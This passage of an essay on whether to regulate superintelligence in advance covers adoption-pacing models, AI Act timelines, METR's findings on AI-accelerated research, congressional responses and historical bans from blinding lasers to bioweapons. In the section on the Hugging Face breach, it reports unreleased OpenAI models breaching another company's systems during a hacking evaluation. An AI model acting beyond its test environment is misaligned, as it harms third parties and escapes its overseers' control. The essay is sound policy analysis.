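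Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and add the others as confidence grows.

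In the example, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more promising technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, while a short delay loses only a small part of its large future benefits. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

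Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments that cannot set such taxes can still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

This supports a slow rollout of a technology that exists, which is different from a ban on developing one that does not. The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend on numbers that nobody knows. If a disaster typically took two years to become apparent instead of twenty, the slower case, 2.6 per cent, would fall from about 43 years to about 12 under the paper's formula. The model also represents society as a single household that never dies, so a delay does it very little harm. A delay could do much more harm to people who would die before the new technology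 reached their hospital.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology, which they admit is a simplification. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) drop this assumption. In their model, people learn both by waiting and by expanding the technology, and no one can reverse an expansion. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may expand the technology in each period, and raise the cap at a pace that depends on what people have learned.

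Such a cap works well even if the regulator does not know what the company knows. Companies in the model are more willing to take risks than society is, so a company that chooses to go slower than the cap allows must have found something that would worry society too. The cap leaves it free to slow down. Unlike many other policies, this one also gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has gone and stop anyone who exceeds the cap, and it does not specify where the cap should be.

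Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In hindsight they consider it premature, because later systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal about the risks. They wrote this in June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The years without significant harm after 2023 support their view, but a pause can be a sensible precaution even if the harm never comes.

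### How long a law takes

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for lawmakers to pass a law and for the law to take effect. The EU's AI Act shows how long that can take. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose staff or run power grids.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
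| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Original date for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| New date for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

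On 29 June 2026, five weeks before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin, EU governments gave final approval to the amendment that set the new dates. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, says the delay should ensure that technical standards and other support are in place before enforcement starts. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, from another firm, says businesses had worried about the August 2026 date because there were too few standards and guidelines. So more than a year of the delay resulted from unfinished preparation after the legislature had passed the law.

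Legislatures can move faster. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's Council, dates the proposal for the delay to November 2025, so the process took about seven months. Postponing a burden is easier than imposing one, so the duties for general-purpose models are a better example. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for these models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the duties that negotiators then worked out applied less than three years later. Negotiators could do this because they already had a bill in progress to which they could add the duties. Congress passed the Patriot Act within about six weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only after nearly 3,000 people had died.

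### How fast AI is moving

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluator METR into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. More computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

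The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so progress may be slower on tasks without them.

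At twice the earlier pace, the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force would contain as much progress as six and a half years did before, and at 1.4 times, as much as four and a half years did. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If that extrapolation were even roughly right, a law that took as long as the AI Act would come into force years too late.

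The episode also shows that a warning can reach the public without much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, since publishing the evidence might have sped up the race, but the redactions left lawmakers with a conclusion they could not check.

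In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders therefore learned in November of a sign that may have been present in July, and they did so because Anthropic had given METR access. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

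This is some comfort to people who would wait, because the sign appeared while the risk was still low. But later signs may be harder to read. In another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faster progress and weaker measurements both make a timely warning less likely.

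### What followed the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, a limited failure of the kind Hanson predicted, tests whether a warning produces a law. The public first heard of it in the middle of the month, when Hugging Face reported a security incident. They learned that an AI was responsible about a week later, on 21 July, when, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while the company was testing their hacking abilities.

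A law drafted soon after a warning can still be poorly targeted. Two days after OpenAI's statement, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Sweezy (2026), in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, says this power would go to the Department of Homeland Security. On its own, it would probably not have stopped the breach, because officials can only shut down a model if they know that it is misbehaving. A duty to report incidents quickly, or an inspection of OpenAI's test environment, would have addressed the problem more directly.

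More members of Congress turned their attention to AI in September. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from the company. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by 14 September, although some aimed to help the industry grow. A day later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence the following week. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers and a separate plan for catastrophic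 risks.

The breach was not the only cause of this activity. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes talks on a safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. People familiar with the talks said the main reason for them was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over fears that AI would get out of control. A public resignation may move politicians more than a technical incident does, which would make their response harder to predict from the seriousness of the warning.

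By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI's statement, Congress had enacted none of these bills. The White House moved faster, and President Trump signed an accord with several AI companies on 29 September, 70 days after the statement. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments.

Four and a half months is a short time for Congress, and an election fell within it. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September but warned that the process might not be quick. A new Congress may still pass a strong law in 2027, and if it does so before anything worse happens, the warning will have come in time. So far, the breach has shown that a small harm can get politicians' attention within days, but not yet that this attention leads to a law.

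A warning therefore comes in time only if the danger first appears on a small scale, someone outside the company finds out, and lawmakers act before the larger harm arrives. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, all three happen about half the time. In the invented example, an early rule would then have to hit its target about 60 per cent of the time to be better than waiting.

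## What happened when earlier technologies were regulated in advance

Governments have made rules for unbuilt technologies since at least 1899, so there is some evidence on how often such rules achieve their aims. But a rule can look successful without having any effect, for example if it bans something impossible. Judging each case therefore depends on what existed when lawmakers wrote the rule, what people did afterwards, and whether they would have acted differently without it.

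### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the campaign that followed, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments took little interest because they thought such weapons were science fiction.

By spring 1995, blinding laser weapons were close to production. Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair and promised in a leaflet that it would injure or "dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch listed eight countries with reported laser weapon programmes but believed none had begun full-scale production.

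The United States still opposed a ban on blinding lasers in January 1995. A report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress made the Pentagon reconsider, and it changed its policy on 1 September. On 13 October a UN-sponsored conference adopted a protocol that forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No country is known to have used one in war since.

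The negotiations almost certainly ended the American programme. On 5 October, while the conference was still sitting, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop work on the rifle laser, saying it wanted to prevent a dangerous new weapon from spreading. There were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser too. The protocol achieved this without inspections and, as FAS notes, without forbidding states to develop or stockpile the weapons.

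But armies gave up very little under the ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch reported that, by some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers without fully fielding one. The ban still allows soldiers to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, and to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, see the protocol as a model for banning these weapons before they exist, as Human Rights Watch argues in *Precedent for Preemption*. Crootof (2015) replies in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the laser ban was an unusually easy case. She lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, armies have another way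 to do the same job, and others can identify violations. Most applied to blinding lasers, but only one, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

Crootof also points out that governments knew exactly which ability they were giving up, although nobody had used it in battle. The laser ban came well after people understood the weapon, whereas a ban on superintelligence would come much earlier.

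### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in 1967, forbids states to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the moon. At the time, nobody had put a nuclear weapon into orbit, but both superpowers already had satellites and warheads, and in 1962 the United States had exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific.

No state is known to have broken this rule. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile designed to send a warhead partway round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The American government decided that this did not violate the treaty, because the weapon never went into full orbit and the tests carried no warhead.

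Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, explain why such treaties lasted. Only two countries really had to agree, the ban was simple, and the forbidden weapons had little military value. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, whereas a missile in a silo can hit the same target within about half an hour of an order. The treaty probably helped by assuring each side that the other would not put bombs in orbit, but both had good reasons not to.

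Those reasons may be weakening. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing an orbital nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the ban. Armies and economies depend on satellites far more than they did in 1967, so a weapon that could disable hundreds of them at once is now more useful to an attacker.

### Cloned babies and fourteen-day-old embryos

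Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human babies, which nobody had attempted. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban, though some states have banned it.

No scientist has shown that a cloned baby exists, even in countries without a ban, so the bans can't be the whole explanation. Cloning is also dangerous and inefficient. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Chinese scientists placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to produce the two cloned monkeys they announced in 2018. Anyone who tried this with humans would need many women to accept failed pregnancies, and few parents want a clone enough to take part.

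Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 almost failed to cover cloning, because it defined an embryo partly by completed fertilisation, which a cloned embryo never goes through. In November 2001 the High Court held that cloned embryos were outside the Act. The gap did no harm, because cloning was difficult and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later overturned the ruling by reading the definition in the light of the Act's purpose.

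The same Act contains one of the best examples of a successful rule made in advance, a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. After the first test-tube baby was born in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider research on human embryos. Its 1984 report recommended the fourteen-day limit, although no laboratory could then keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. The first trace of the future body appears at about fourteen days, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins.

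Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 wrote into law a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, with a licensing authority and up to ten years in prison for offenders. For a quarter of a century the limit barely restricted scientists, because embryos died before reaching it. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for twelve to thirteen days. Both ended their experiments because of the limit, although no federal statute required the American team to stop.

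The scientists could apparently have continued and said why they did not, which is unusually good evidence that the fourteen-day limit changed their behaviour. The limit also made research possible. In 1985 a bill to end embryo research had won an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and the limit gave worried politicians a reason to permit research within it, so scientists had more to gain by observing it.

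The limit may not last. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending it to 28 days, now that researchers can learn something from older embryos.

### Balloons and gas at The Hague

The delegates to the 1899 peace conference at The Hague had much less success. One of their declarations banned, for five years, the dropping of explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Armies already had balloons, but they were poorly suited to bombing. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) describes an Austrian attack on Venice in 1849 in which some of the balloons drifted back and exploded over the Austrians. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, argued that balloons were too inaccurate to use without killing civilians, but he expected them to improve, so he proposed the five-year limit.

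By the time a second conference considered renewing the ban in 1907, engineers had built airships that could steer. Of the 44 states present, 27 accepted the renewal, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan refused. France had the strongest air force and Germany a large fleet of airships, while Britain and the United States, which both accepted, had hardly any military aircraft.

Italy soon bombed Turkish forces from the air. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* repeats a newspaper report that a bomb from an Italian airship killed four civilians near Tripoli. In 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, and Germany went on to kill about 1,400 people in air raids on Britain. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany did this despite the Hague prohibitions, but the 1899 ban had expired and Germany had refused to sign its replacement. The new ban also stopped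 applying in any war that a non-signatory joined. So the ban failed mainly because the countries with aircraft did not join it.

The five-year limit could have been a model for making laws that can be corrected, since it made governments reconsider the ban when they knew more. By 1907, they had learned that they wanted the weapon. The renewed ban was supposed to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place. According to the Lieber Institute, neither the United States nor China has formally withdrawn, so the balloon treaty may still apply between them. Ukraine, which never joined, has recently used balloons to carry explosives and drones into Russia.

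The delegates also tried to ban gas shells, which did not exist in 1899. Alfred Mahan, a naval historian and American delegate, voted against the ban for much the same reason that LeCun gives for not regulating advanced AI. He argued that nobody knew whether gas would be more or less merciful than existing weapons, and that only once someone had produced a gas shell would "men be able to vote intelligently". He also thought it illogical to forbid choking men with gas while allowing a torpedo to drown several hundred sailors at night.

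Davis agreed with Mahan in *The Rules of War on Land*, a 1907 memorandum for the American delegation. He could find no government investigating gas shells, and he thought balloons very unlikely to become bombers. He concluded that the first conference had been wrong to legislate on weapons that were "not in existence". Armies had used both weapons within eight years.

The delegates judged the danger better than their critics did, but the ban they wrote was too narrow. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covered only "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread harmful gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that it had not fired any projectiles.

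A better definition would probably not have saved the ban. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany had already fired gas-filled shells twice and stopped relying on them because they did not work. All sides were desperate to break the deadlock in the trenches, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. Within months Britain was using chlorine as well, and both sides later fired gas shells openly. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people in the war.

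A later ban worked much better. In 1925 states agreed not to use chemical weapons, and in the Second World War the major armies hardly used them against each other, despite having huge stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth think the agreement helped, but less than the fact that generals now knew gas would not win the war and would bring retaliation. This supports Mahan in one respect, since governments could judge gas much better after they had fought a war with it.

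The drafters of the laser protocol avoided the problem that the word "sole" had caused in the gas declaration. Doswald-Beck recalls that France took "specifically designed" to mean designed exclusively for blinding, which would have let a manufacturer evade the ban by giving a laser a second use. The Red Cross asked the delegates to settle the point, and the final text covers lasers even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first since 1868 to ban a weapon before its use in battle, but the gas declaration had also done so.

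### The red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 had the opposite problem. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses. The Act limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag.

Parliament wrote its locomotive law for a machine that already existed, but defined a locomotive broadly enough to include vehicles moved by any power other than an animal's, so when petrol cars reached Britain in the 1890s, the law treated them as road locomotives. Parliament had dropped the general requirement for a red flag in 1878, but the remaining speed limits held cars to walking pace, which gave people little reason to buy one. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

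The Act, often blamed for Britain's late start in making cars, must have discouraged some inventors, but the delay was fairly short, because Karl Benz had patented his car only ten years before the exemption. By 1913 Britain was making more cars than Germany. The Act may have done more damage to light steam carriages, which inventors could have developed in the 1860s and 1870s, though nobody can say how good those would have become.

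American aviation law suited jets because they can crash like any other aircraft, but the Locomotive Act suited light cars poorly because they did not share the steam engine's main faults. A general definition is useful if later machines are dangerous in the same way as earlier ones, and harmful if they are not. The Locomotive Act also set a speed limit of four miles an hour, whereas aviation law gave officials the power to change numerical limits.

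### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could insert genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics, though no one had yet done so. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

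The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. For example, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into binding guidelines for its grant holders. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments. The agency began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated.

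Nobody is known to have broken the pause, and the feared organisms never appeared. The caution may have been unnecessary, because later research suggested that the risks of most of this work were small. It also did little to delay the technology. The pause lasted seven months, scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. The process fits Collingridge's advice closely, because the scientists chose a restriction that they could easily loosen once they learned more.

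The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The people who understood the risk were also doing the experiments, and most worked in universities. Few had money at stake, since the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, opened only in 1976. A scientist who ignored the pause risked losing future grants and the respect of colleagues, whereas an AI company that paused for seven months in 2026 would risk losing customers and investors.

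### Gene-edited babies

Some governments banned editing the genes of future children well before anyone had a good tool for doing so. In 1997 a European convention prohibited changes to the genes that people pass on, and in 2003 Chinese guidelines ruled out editing embryos for reproduction, though they carried no criminal penalty. In 2012 biologists developed CRISPR, a technique that made gene editing much cheaper and more precise.

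In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had worked in secret, and a Chinese court found that he had used forged ethics documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China made such editing a specific crime in 2021.

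The rules did not stop He Jiankui, but they probably stopped others. Many laboratories and fertility clinics could do the same work, yet nobody is known to have repeated it. Medical demand is weak, though, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Demand may grow if embryo editing becomes safer, and in 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on it.

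One breach in all these years is a good record for this kind of rule. The experiment put three children at risk, which was serious, but it endangered no one else. People who fear superintelligence would consider the same record for AI rules a complete failure, because they think a single breach could kill everyone.

### Mirror bacteria

The closest present-day parallel to a ban on superintelligence concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of most of them. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

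In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned of these dangers and asked for a halt to work on making such organisms. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. The group included researchers who might have built one, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the issue.

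The warning about mirror life has won wide support. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the biologist John Glass says that nearly everyone agrees with that description. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, but Ireland found that preventing it was harder than one might expect. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. In October, *The Economist* called for limits before the technology appears, according to the Russian news report *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить всё живое* (Life.ru, 2026).

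It is hard to decide which stage of the research to ban. Mirror molecules are harmless on their own and may make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would produce these medicines much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Banning only the finished bacterium would leave the law until late in the process, while banning the ribosome would forbid something useful. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence have the same problem with AI that can do AI research.

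In other ways mirror bacteria are much easier to ban than AI. Nobody would make much money from a living mirror bacterium, and an army could not protect its own soldiers from one. The scientists who understand mirror bacteria best also largely agree about the danger, while Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the danger of AI.

### The bans that nobody remembers

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Grace looked more widely for valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics, and she lists ten kinds, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. She concludes that people often hold a technology back to leave time for caution, and that economic pressure is weaker than people tend to assume. As further evidence, she points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a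 mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

She presents her list as a starting point. She guesses at the value of each technology, and most entries are delays, which are easier to achieve than permanent bans. Some also illustrate the risks of caution. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s. The infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide during that time, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

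Other technologies stalled without a famous ban. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Cases of successful restraint are easy to overlook because a machine that nobody built leaves only some papers in an archive. If a government drops a project because it is dangerous, historians may later assume that it would never have worked. Failed bans, such as the one on poison gas, are well known and much easier to find. The usual histories therefore probably make restraint look rarer than it is.

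But another bias makes restraint look more effective than it is. Governments find it easy to ban what nobody wants, and those bans hold. To see how the two biases combine, suppose that governments ban 100 invented technologies in advance. Hardly anyone wants 80 of them, and all 80 bans hold. The other 20 are valuable, and only 5 of those bans hold. The overall success rate is 85 per cent, but for valuable technologies, which are the ones that resemble AI, it is 25 per cent. If historians remember all 15 failures and only 10 of the successes, they will report a rate of 40 per cent, which is wrong for both groups.

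Longer lists do not solve this, because someone still has to judge how much people wanted each technology. The reasons for a decision are also hard to separate, because governments have cancelled projects over danger, cost, rivalry between departments and the belief that something else would do the job better, often all at once. Comparing the cases is therefore more useful than counting them.

### What separates the cases

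| Rule | Value of what it forbade | Ease of spotting a breach | Possible builders | The line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, since armies can dazzle instead | Easy in battle, hard in storage | Many armies | Clear | Held, partly because of the rule |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low, since missiles worked better | Hard once a satellite is sealed | Two at first | Clear, apart from partial orbits | Held, with some help from the rule |
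| Human cloning, from 1997 | Low | Hard until someone announces it | Many laboratories | Clear | Held, mostly for other reasons |
| Fourteen-day limit, 1990 | None until about 2016, then some | Fairly easy in licensed laboratories | Few laboratories | Very clear | Held because of the rule |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Low at first, then high | Easy | A few great powers | Clear, but temporary | Failed once airships worked |
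| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown until the war | Easy | A few great powers | Clear, but too narrow | Failed |
| Locomotive Act, 1865 | High for cars | Easy | Many inventors | Too broad | Held, but hit the wrong machine |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High for science, not yet for business | Fairly easy through grants and journals | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly clear | Held, then relaxed |
| Gene-edited babies, from 1997 | Low for most parents | Hard before birth | Many clinics | Clear | One known offender |
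| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Low | Hard | Few laboratories | Clear only at the end | Too early to judge |

Of the columns in the table, value best explains which bans held. Most of the bans that held forbade things people could do without. The same pattern appeared at the 1899 conference, where delegates banned gas shells and balloon bombs but refused to ban automatic rifles. No army had adopted these rifles yet, but they were clearly going to be useful. Davis records that Russia was the only great power to vote for the rifle ban.

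A weapon's value can also change after the ban, as it did for balloons. Scharre and Lamberth note that a new weapon is easier to give up because no army depends on it yet, but that governments may hesitate because they do not know what they are giving up. An early ban may therefore pass easily and then collapse once people learn what the technology is worth. Investors already expect very large profits from advanced AI, and governments expect military advantages, so a ban on superintelligence would immediately face the resistance that the balloon ban met only in 1907.

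Whether a ban holds depends only partly on detecting violations. Everyone could see the gas at Ypres, but that did not prevent the attack. The laser protocol has held without inspectors. Inspections are most useful where each side would willingly give up a technology but fears that the other is cheating, which may describe some governments' attitude to superintelligence. Where governments want the technology more than they fear it, detecting violations will not be enough to stop them.

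A clear line helps, especially one based on purpose. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that rules for new weapons describe what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details go out of date. An 1868 declaration banned exploding bullets by forbidding any explosive projectile lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely use lighter ones against equipment, which violates the declaration's wording, but they still avoid bullets meant to explode inside a person. Crozier warned in 1899 that defining a principle by listing details invites others to get round it. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research is an exception, because days of growth are closely tied to what people cared about and, unlike a count of computing operations, do not lose their meaning as technology improves.

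Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI would be as unworkable as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century, but that states might still agree to forbid particular uses. The industrial powers' rules on aircraft and submarines failed because the limits they placed on wartime use proved impractical, not because the machines were hard to define.

The column for the number of builders looks the most favourable to a ban on superintelligence. Only a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, can train the most advanced models. That is closer to the situation in 1967, when there were two space powers, than to embryo editing, which many clinics could do. But having few builders is not enough if they all want the technology. Several of the few great powers that could have bombed a city from the air in 1914 did so.

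## Who gained when earlier rules bound only those who obeyed

Most of the advance bans that held were on things few people wanted, so they hardly test the warning that rules on technologies worth having favour bad actors. Rules on germ weapons, encryption, hacking tools, personal data, e-cigarettes and refrigerants are a better test. Nearly all of these things existed when governments regulated them, but whether a careless company ignored a rule depended on what it would gain and who was watching, much as it would with a new technology. Legislators writing rules for unbuilt AI will also know less than the people who drafted these earlier rules, so they will probably make the same mistakes more often.

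### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had already ended its own programme and proposed a treaty. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids member states to develop, produce or transfer such weapons. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of verification.

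When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was starting what FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls a massive expansion of its programme, which became the largest any country has run. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, set up in 1973 as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It had some forty research and production sites, according to FAS's *Biopreparat*. Scientists there used new genetic engineering techniques to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

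This is selective compliance on the largest scale, but the treaty probably did not cause it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971, before anyone had signed. The existing Soviet programme had stagnated, and by one insider's account the military considered closing it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped revive it. He feared Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West after decades of an official campaign against genetics, and he realised the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine. Several former colleagues told Zilinskas and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ warfare.

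CISSM thinks Soviet leaders saw the American decision to give up germ weapons as a chance to gain an advantage that nobody could match. But Zilinskas suggests that the decision may also have helped the Soviet officers who considered these weapons useless, since the Americans had apparently reached the same view. Many other officials did not believe that the Americans had given them up. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on them, and for a time American agencies encouraged that belief. CISSM describes an operation that used double agents to mislead Moscow about American germ weapons, and after 1969 spread a false story of a secret programme. The operation ended in mid-1971. The available Politburo records do not mention the story, so nobody can show that it made a difference.

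Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would probably have been about as large. It might even have been larger, because the treaty forced the Soviet Union to hide the work, which kept it from using the weapons openly as a deterrent. The treaty did give the programme some cover, because Soviet diplomats answered American complaints by accusing Washington of harming the treaty.

The Soviet military gained little from its monopoly. CISSM finds that it stockpiled only older types of agent, had no long-range missile to carry them, and may never have had a clear plan for using them. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and its defensive research, so it lost little by its restraint. Soviet citizens suffered the clearest harm when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

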